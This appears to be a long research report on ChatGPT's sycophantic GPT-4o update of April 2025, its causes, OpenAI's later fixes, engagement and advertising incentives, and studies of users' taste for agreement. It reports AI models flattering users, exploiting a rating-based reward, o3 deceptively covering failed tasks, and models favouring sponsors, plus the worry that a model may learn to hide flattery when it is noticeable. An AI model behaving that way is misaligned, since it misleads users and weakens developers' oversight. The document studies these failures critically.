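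On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The teams behind ChatGPT met that day in San Francisco to work out what had gone wrong.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG inside the company. On Sunday night, Altman had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying." Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG. OpenAI didn't go further back because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In posts that week, OpenAI told users that they now had a version with more balanced behavior. GG was probably more balanced than HH, but Altman had just described it as too sycophantic.

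OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. The report adds that such adjustments have less effect than further training.

The choice of GG mattered because HH was available for only a few days, while some people's troubling conversations with ChatGPT went on for much longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The reporters don't attribute the cases to HH, and some of the conversations they describe began before its release.

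### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI has confirmed that it added user ratings to the reward, that it released the model despite its testers' doubts, and that the model was noticeably more sycophantic. The company was much less certain about why the model changed. In what it called an "early assessment," it wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part." It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably contributed.

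A new signal that favors flattery could outweigh the primary signal in the total even if the primary signal is unchanged. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave the signals or said what the primary signal measures, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

The Times account is more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Lambert, writing from outside OpenAI, similarly suggested that the company had trained a scorer to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the model could exploit this scorer too easily. He also quotes John Schulman, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. This condition applies to thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT, which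 always come from the person who asked the question.

OpenAI could separate the causes by retraining HH without the thumbs-up ratings and keeping everything else the same, then doing the same for the memory changes and the fresher data. It has not published such a test. Until it does, there are several reasons not to blame the ratings alone.

GG is one of them. OpenAI describes the ratings signal as new in the April update, yet Altman thought the March version was already too sycophantic. In March, he and other executives had also received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Something had evidently changed before April. Ratings may already have played some part, because OpenAI says in its first post that it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models. Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on the second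 post, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have trained on the ratings in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's two posts don't make clear how it had used them earlier.

Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that adding a profile of the user made all 14 models they tested more likely to agree inappropriately. If McLaughlin was right about the system message, some of the flattery came from written instructions rather than training.

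The role of fresher training data is harder to assess, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take it seriously. The researchers studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After learning to predict text, a model normally trains on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and only then on people's preferences. The researchers tested whether each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, adopted the user's stated opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice.

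Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three models was present before preference training began. On each of three tests, every model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The individual datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy all came from the supervised stage. They conclude that developers' choices of training examples may be more to blame than users' preferences.

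That finding applies only partly to GPT-4o. The open models learned from fixed collections of compared answers, not from the live ratings of a product with 500 million weekly users. Yang and colleagues also asked where a finished model's sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain a sharp rise between two versions. A model could pick up most of its sycophancy early and still become noticeably more sycophantic when its developer adds a reward for being liked. The ratings remain the most likely main cause of the jump from GG to HH, since OpenAI and the employees who spoke to the Times both point to them, but they are a poor explanation for the sycophancy already in GG.

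Meta has been warier of using such ratings directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the company built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the stated aim of raising engagement. Even so, the team based its main reward on the choices of trained annotators, because it found users' reactions too noisy. It trained a model to predict thumbs-ups, but used the predictions only to select examples for further training. The team considers it an open research question how to use such reactions well in reinforcement learning.

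### Why test users liked what others hated

The people in OpenAI's A/B test preferred HH, but within days of its full release ChatGPT's most vocal users were ridiculing it. OpenAI hasn't said how many people took part in the test, how long it lasted, or how large HH's lead was, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

A/B tests measure net effects, which may partly explain why the update tested well but drew so many complaints. Suppose that out of every 1,000 users, a new version brings back 20 who would otherwise have stayed away the next day and puts off 14 who would otherwise have returned. The test would show a gain of 0.6 percentage points, favoring the new version. But among 500 million weekly users, 14 in every 1,000 is 7 million people, more than enough to produce widespread complaints on social media.

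Daily return rates are also a poor measure of dislike. Many people need ChatGPT for work and will open it the next day even if its praise irritates them. Users who come back to coax out another absurd compliment for a screenshot also count as returning.

People in a test also see the answers alone. Someone who hears that an idea is brilliant might well believe it, or at least enjoy it. After the full release, that person could see online that ChatGPT had praised a business idea for a soggy cereal cafe just as warmly. VentureBeat quotes an X user whose sister, who doesn't work in technology, was finding the chatbot hard to trust because it validated everything. Goldman was also pleased at first, then became suspicious. If this is common, flattery should score well on the first few answers and worse as people learn that everybody gets it. In its first post, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't fully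 accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which may reflect the same pattern.

A longer A/B test might not have revealed this. The public objected in less than three days, while the Meta team ran its tests for seven. OpenAI lacked a measure that would register the objection, because ratings and return visits don't record users' reasons. The complaints on X appeared as quickly as the ratings, but they included the offending answer and explained what was wrong with it. The Model Behavior team's warning had the same advantage.

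The backlash doesn't prove that most people disliked HH, either. The people who post about AI on X are an unusual group, and users who liked the compliments had little reason to write about them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people who could choose among neutral, challenging and sycophantic assistants favored the sycophantic ones. The A/B test may have accurately measured what most users enjoyed in the short run.

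Public complaints are also an unreliable safeguard because they work best against obvious flattery. GG had been in use for about four weeks before HH without a reaction strong enough to make OpenAI withdraw it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious." If HH's flattery had been subtler, it might have kept its higher return rate and stayed in the product.

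### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI's two posts contain a long list of commitments. Outsiders can check only some of them.

| Commitment | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Done for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | Done in several ways |
| Train models away from sycophancy | Done for GPT-5 |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Announced at least one later change in tone |
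| Let users choose among several personalities | Available by late 2025 |
| Let behavior problems block a launch | Outsiders can't check |
| Give expert testers' judgment more weight | Outsiders can't check |
| Offer some updates to volunteers first | Promised only for "some cases" |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | Outsiders can't check |

The clearest evidence is in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI had the model respond to conversations like those in real use, scored each answer for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. This penalized the kind of answer that thumbs-ups had encouraged. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better.

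OpenAI also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests of GPT-5, which addresses the main gap in its testing of HH. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did the scoring itself. If it used the same grader in training and testing, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader marks down.

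The first post had also promised more safeguards for honesty. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the more deliberate "thinking" version tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. When OpenAI removed the images from questions that depended on them, this version gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% and 61%. Users' ratings can discourage such candor about an assistant's own failures, as Williams and colleagues found with failed bookings.

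OpenAI had also been studying emotional reliance in April 2025 but hadn't yet made it part of its launch process. In October 2025, it published results from a new set of tests for emotional reliance in an addendum to the system card. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards.

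OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the most ambitious new check, which came in June 2026. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes the old model's last answer and has a candidate model write a new one. Graders then count how often the candidate misbehaves. The company tried this on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations and predicted how common 20 kinds of bad behavior would be after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a problem that occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers might have been predicted to occur 15 times. The worst errors were around ten times larger.

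In April 2025, OpenAI could have used such a replay to run the same ordinary conversations through GG and HH and count the unearned praise in each. That would have given the Model Behavior team the figure it lacked, but only if somebody had first built a grader for praise. The method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also generates only one new answer per conversation, so it would miss a model that gradually draws someone into a delusion over many turns.

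OpenAI has become somewhat more open about small changes. When it later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier," it announced the change and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, though the announcement gave no figures. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement. The person who started the thread was about to release a product built on GPT-5 and couldn't tell whether the new personality would also reach businesses using the API.

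The promises about decision-making are the hardest to verify, because OpenAI would have to reveal that it had held a model back or that testers had overruled a good A/B result. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials of US government agencies, noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged an independent check of them. It asked who had approved the April update, how the update had scored on OpenAI's internal measures, and what score would have stopped it.

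State governments may get some of those answers. In June 2026, 42 states sent OpenAI a subpoena covering how it keeps users engaged and handles sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The company told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively."

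## Retention targets, warmer models and advertising after the rollback

By August 2025, OpenAI had changed how it used people's ratings and had begun to penalize sycophancy in training. The company still tracked how often people came back to ChatGPT, so users' behavior could shape it in another way.

### Selection by retention

A developer can shape an assistant around return visits without using them as a training signal. It can build several candidates, A/B test them, release the one that brings the most people back, and build the next candidates from that one. OpenAI chose HH partly this way. Over many releases, this selection has the effect of a training reward, because any trait that brings people back becomes more common, whether or not anyone wanted it.

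Suppose a developer builds two candidates for each release, one slightly more flattering than the current assistant and one slightly less, and releases the one that does better in a retention test. The candidates also differ in other ways, such as speed and accuracy, so the more flattering one wins only 65% of the time. After 20 releases, the assistant will on average have moved 13 steps toward flattery and 7 steps away from it. It has an 88% chance of being more flattering than it was at the start, even though nobody at the company has asked for flattery or measured it.

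Selecting which version of a model to release by its retention rate is a cruder way to shape behavior than training. Training can use scores for millions of answers, while a retention test gives one figure per version, and the developer can choose only among the versions its engineers built. But selection is easier to overlook, because a developer could remove every thumbs-up from its training data and still favor flattery by releasing the version with the best return rate. It could guard against this by measuring sycophancy in the same A/B test, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but it would then have to decide how much retention to give up for a more candid model.

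Developers can also raise retention substantially by training scorers on user behavior that goes along with it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a 30-day A/B test of three such scorers, each with its own group of new users. By day 30, retention was 12% higher with a scorer that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation than with no scorer. It was 25% higher with a scorer that predicted whether the user would accept an answer without asking for another try, and 30% higher with one that predicted both. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The gains don't show that the chatbot became more flattering, because people may ask for another try when an answer is wrong or when it is dull.

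### Why people return to something that isn't helping

An online platform that only wants to make its users happy can still fail if it treats what they do as evidence of what they want, because people often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model. The model is based on the example of a party where guests finish a bowl of potato chips they would rather not eat, and the host makes matters worse by refilling it.

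The model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes the current item, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the considered self's benefit as the user's real benefit. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, while it is still interested.
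- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness."

A visit has two phases. In the first, the considered self is getting something out of the content. This lasts for 1 / (1 − q) items on average, and each gives a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase, the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for another p / (1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs the user W and gives nothing in return. The expected benefit S and the expected number of items T are therefore:

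S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

If S would be negative, the considered self stays away and both are zero. The table shows what happens as p rises when v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Items consumed (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

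The platform can observe T but not S. As it makes its content more moreish, it sees T rise steadily until users abruptly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey." They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

Engagement can also rise for a good reason. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.8, the user again consumes five items, but the net benefit is 10 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by the length of visits. Engagement can also rise because content takes longer to give people what they came for, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant could raise engagement in the same way by spreading its advice over six messages.

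In this model, engagement means the length of a visit. The considered self decides whether to visit, so the basic version doesn't show return visits rising while satisfaction falls. Counting days instead of items allows it to show this. Suppose the would-be cheese seller has two days' worth of useful questions for an assistant but finds its encouragement so pleasant that, after each day's use, there is a 75% chance of opening it again the next day out of habit. By the same arithmetic, the user opens it on five days on average and gets a quarter of the benefit that two days would have given. This requires people to open the app on impulse, which is plausible for a phone app but goes beyond what the paper assumes.

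Even people who don't act on impulse might return every day to a flattering assistant if its advice seems excellent. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can accurately estimate how much they gain from a platform, but the cheese seller can't, because the advice won't look bad until the business has lost money.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI does track how often people return, though, and takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

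Kleinberg and colleagues partly support that view. They suggest that a platform look at how many people choose to visit as well as how long they stay. If visits get longer but fewer people come, the content is probably moreish and not very useful. If both rise, users are more likely to be benefiting. Return visits are therefore a better measure than time spent, though they would still mislead a developer when users return from habit or because they wrongly believe the advice is good.

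Surveys could help separate these groups, and so could the break reminders OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions that August. In the model, a reminder gives the considered self a chance to take over, so people who are only hooked will tend to leave, while those who still want something will carry on. If many users left right after a reminder, OpenAI would have reason to suspect that longer sessions weren't doing them much good.

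OpenAI already had some evidence that heavy use doesn't always benefit users. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used it most. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm, because people who are already lonely or unwell may talk to a chatbot more. But a developer that counted their frequent use as a success would have misjudged how they were doing.

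### The reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025. By OpenAI's count, sycophantic answers were about 70% less common. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how the ChatGPT forum on Reddit quickly filled with complaints.

Some users complained that the change had disrupted their workflows, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Others felt they had lost a companion. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression with a "warmth and understanding that felt... human." Users also told OpenAI that the new model was colder. By Sunday, three days after the release, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it returned for paying users.

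Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work was a mistake. When OpenAI released GPT-5, users lost the ability to choose their model, got no warning, and faced new usage limits. Because these changes came together, the backlash is much weaker evidence of a demand for flattery than it would have been if OpenAI had changed only GPT-4o's tendency to flatter.

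It also isn't clear how many people felt this way. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and even a very popular Reddit post represents a tiny fraction of them. In a sample of conversations taken after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" in 0.15% of users. Of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by the fall, that would be about 1.2 million people, enough to cause an uproar even if they barely affected an average across all users.

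The complaints in April and August seem contradictory, since users first mocked ChatGPT for being too flattering and then mourned the model that had flattered them. The complaints may have come from different people, and someone can also dislike obvious flattery but still miss a warm tone. In principle, OpenAI could have restored the warmth without the flattery, but Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments with warmer models suggest that this requires care.

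OpenAI soon made GPT-5 friendlier and later offered a choice of personalities, including "candid," "quirky" and "friendly." In mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," so ChatGPT could again act more like a friend for users who wanted that.

Letting users choose an assistant's personality has an advantage for candor. Someone who picks "candid" on a calm day has asked for unwelcome news before knowing what it will be, and may be less likely to resent it when it comes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the considered self made the choice. But the people who most need to hear that their plan won't work may be the ones who choose "friendly." For them, it matters a great deal whether the setting changes only the assistant's tone or also its judgment.

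### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

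Daily active users are the people who use a product on a given day. OpenAI could raise that number by attracting new people or by getting existing users to come more often. If its users opened ChatGPT an average of three days a week, raising the average to 3.15 would meet the goal. Faster answers or better search might achieve that, so the goal didn't require a more agreeable model. But Turley had linked the company's competitive trouble to a model that was less validating than its predecessor, so an employee choosing between two candidate models would have known which result management hoped for.

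OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and repeated its argument that return visits show usefulness. The company could pursue both healthy engagement and return visits, but it would need a way to tell healthy visits from other kinds, which a target for daily users doesn't provide.

The pressure increased in November, when Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed ChatGPT on several tests. On December 1, Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red," one step above orange in the company's priority system, according to Search Engine Journal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through people familiar with it, who said Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. Altman wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025) and postponed other projects,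 including advertising.

The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo and published its main points. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, which summarizes the newspaper's first report, Altman asked for improvements in personalization, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could handle, arranged daily calls and moved staff between teams. Most of this would make an assistant more useful without making it more flattering. Personalization may be an exception, given what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found about user profiles.

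In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann relays two further instructions from a later Journal report. Altman wanted the company to make "better use of user signals" and to top leaderboards such as LM Arena. Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI was relying more heavily on user feedback to raise engagement, even at the risk of more sycophancy. That reading is possible, but "user signals" could also include evidence that an answer failed, such as a user repeating the same question, and the phrase alone doesn't show whether OpenAI planned to use them in training.

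The more specific leaderboard goal concerns LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the voting site whose users most strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. A model could rise in the rankings just by being better, but a developer that trains or selects models to win those votes is relying on preferences with a known bias toward agreement.

The two memos show that seven months after withdrawing HH, OpenAI was again setting goals based on how often people came back and which answers they preferred. By then it had a way to measure sycophancy, which it had lacked in April. Neither memo shows what the company did next.

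OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after first trying to replace it. A company interested only in keeping its most attached users would have had good reason to leave it available. The retirement doesn't establish whether later models were more candid, and there is little recent public evidence on that. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian trade report, described OpenAI as putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* noted that some users found the flattery as bad as ever, but its reviewer got a different result from five tests. Five tests can catch a model that flatters everyone, as HH did, but would probably miss one that flatters users only occasionally.

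### The argument over advertising

The code red delayed ads in ChatGPT only briefly. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI set out its plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, and on February 9 it began a test in the United States. The ads are shown to adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. They are labeled and appear below an answer. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. It doesn't place them near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

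OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that the company would not optimize for time spent, both of which bear on candor. It also said it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why the company refuses ads. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether there was something to sell. OpenAI's promise of independent answers addresses this objection if OpenAI keeps it.

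Anthropic's other objection applies even to ads that don't influence the assistant's answers. Anthropic argues that ads give a company a reason to increase how long people spend with an assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI has disavowed increasing time spent as a goal, but not increasing return visits. The companies therefore agree that time spent is a poor target but disagree about whether return visits are a good sign or a temptation.

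The way OpenAI sells ads helps to explain Anthropic's concern. Advertisers can pay for each thousand times an ad appears or for each click, and they bid in an auction that also takes relevance into account, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). For ads sold by appearance, the revenue from one user is roughly:

revenue = visits × answers per visit × share of answers with an ad × price per appearance

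Suppose a user visits on 12 days a month and sees one ad per visit, worth two cents to OpenAI. That user brings in 24 cents a month. If a friendlier model leads the same user to visit on 15 days, revenue rises to 30 cents, even if the extra conversations are of no use to the user. OpenAI could keep both of its promises and still earn more from that model.

A subscription creates a weaker version of the same incentive. A person who stops using Claude will eventually cancel, so Anthropic has a reason to care about retention. But a subscriber who visits on 15 days pays the same as one who visits on 12 and costs more to serve. Anthropic goes too far when it says Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer." Kleinberg and colleagues' platform had no ads and no profit motive, but it still harmed its users by misinterpreting their behavior.

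Each company's position on ads also suits its business. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and ads let OpenAI earn money from them. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it gives up less by refusing ads, and it gains a selling point. It advertised Claude during the Super Bowl. AIChief reported that Altman responded by calling the company "dishonest" and accusing it of making an expensive product for rich people. He added that more people in Texas use ChatGPT for free than use Claude in the whole United States.

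Altman's argument about access has some force. Many people can't or won't pay $20 a month, and a free assistant with ads may serve them better than a small allowance of messages or none at all. OpenAI also lets people on the free plan turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has drawbacks and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It also leaves open the possibility of changing its mind and promises to explain why if it does.

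### Whether ads have changed ChatGPT's answers

No published study seems to compare ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. OpenAI's own evidence comes from *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai edition of its notice about the ad test. In an update on March 26, the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said people seldom dismissed the ads. It then extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May announced plans for five more countries. The update doesn't explain how OpenAI measured trust. In any case, users can trust an answer that an advertiser has influenced, especially if they have no way to tell.

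Laboratory tests show that models can favor a sponsor at the user's expense when a company asks them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave models situations in which the company's interest conflicted with the user's, and most of the models put the company first in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options 94% of the time. These results show how models respond when told to favor a sponsor, and OpenAI says it doesn't give ChatGPT such instructions.

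Users may have a simple defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits the flight-booking part of the experiment, in which Wu and colleagues had nudged 23 models toward a more expensive sponsored flight. Asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens, was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But users would have to think of asking, and those who trust the assistant have little reason to.

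Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined which users see ads on the free and low-cost plans in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) found that ads drew a reasonable number of clicks but often appeared beside unrelated conversations, and that advertisers ran into problems after users clicked. If OpenAI were shaping answers around its advertisers' products, one might expect the ads to match the conversations more closely, but this is weak evidence either way.

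Researchers could use OpenAI's ad opt-out to test the promise directly. They could set up matching accounts on the free plan, turn ads off in half of them, ask the same product questions from every account, and compare how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser in each group. They would need many repetitions, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and would have to make sure that both groups were getting the same model.

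A test comparing accounts with and without ads could reveal whether an ad was influencing the answer above it. It would not detect the slower effect that worries Anthropic, in which ad revenue makes return visits more valuable and a company gradually favors models that bring people back. That effect would change the model itself, so it would appear equally in both sets of accounts. It could also affect subscribers who never see an ad, if OpenAI chose their model partly by how often free users returned.

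## Experiments on whether users prefer agreeable assistants

The case against retention targets and advertising depends on the assumption that people return more often to an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI's A/B test of HH is consistent with that assumption, but HH differed from the previous version in many ways besides flattery. Four studies published in 2026 tested the effect of agreeableness more directly by instructing the same model to be more or less agreeable and randomly assigning people to the versions. Their results seem at first to conflict.

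### Reassurance against disapproval

The best-known of the four papers, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in March 2026. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, all about conflicts with friends, partners or relatives.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at the center of a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In one, a man told his family about his wife's pregnancy at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The researchers picked four dilemmas in which readers had blamed the person telling the story and GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either a reassuring reply or one saying that the person was in the wrong.

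In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. They instructed both versions to be polite and empathetic.

Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They reported 6% to 8% more trust in the assistant's ability and 6% to 9% more in its integrity. They said they were 13% more likely to bring it similar questions again, a gain of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. Participants who had chatted with the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right about their own conflict than those who had chatted with the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologize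 or make amends.

The disapproving assistant wasn't candid, however, because it had to find fault with the user whatever the facts were. The researchers had asked for conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either side, so an independent judge would sometimes have agreed with the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

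The sycophantic version behaved much like an ordinary assistant. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without telling them which side to take, both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version had. The live experiment therefore roughly compares an ordinary 2025 assistant with a one-sided critic. It is good evidence that people prefer the ordinary assistant, but it can't show whether they would like a more flattering one better still.

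### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about dubious actions, such as lying about when some documents were sent. According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans."

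The 49% figure makes sense only as percentage points. The 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, gives the underlying counts. On the advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. A rate 49% higher would be 58%, but the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts where readers blamed the poster, so a percentage increase over it can't be calculated. On the dubious actions, the models' rate was 47%. The headline figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which rounds to 49. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49% in its text, but its caption for the advice chart correctly puts the models 38 to 55 percentage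 points above humans.

These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position on the user's action. On the advice questions, such replies made up 57% to 86% of model replies, depending on the model, and 68% of human replies. With those replies included, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user 39% of the time, compared with 12% for humans, and two small models were about level with humans. Most models still sided with the user more often than humans did, but they usually took no explicit position.

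### Milder alternatives to flattery

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's view, the challenging one looked for flaws in it, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. All three had the same instructions on tone. Language models tend to approve even without being told to, so the researchers added a second step that removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies.

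Participants knew the assistants only as A, B and C, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version received 273 votes, or 54.6%, compared with the third expected from random choice. The reported test statistic implies that the other two received 125 and 102 votes. The result didn't depend on which assistant people had tried first.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants felt more cared for and more recognized by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, but rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

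These participants seem to have known what they were getting, and many wanted company more than advice. But 227 of the 500 chose an assistant that didn't flatter them. A developer that made the most popular version the default would give nearly half of these people a version they hadn't picked.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested another kind of candid assistant. They instructed an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge claims on their merits, point out bad reasoning, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, while remaining respectful. A baseline version had no special instructions. A "soft-sycophantic" version agreed first and raised concerns gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" version never told users they were wrong.

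The researchers first put all four versions through standard tests. In one, based on the TruthfulQA question set, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. Another measured how often the model accepted a questionable assumption in a user's description of a personal situation. The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, each with one of the four versions.

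| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after pressure | Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 81.9% | 53.0% | Less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than baseline |
| Baseline | 50% | 59.6% | 54.3% | |
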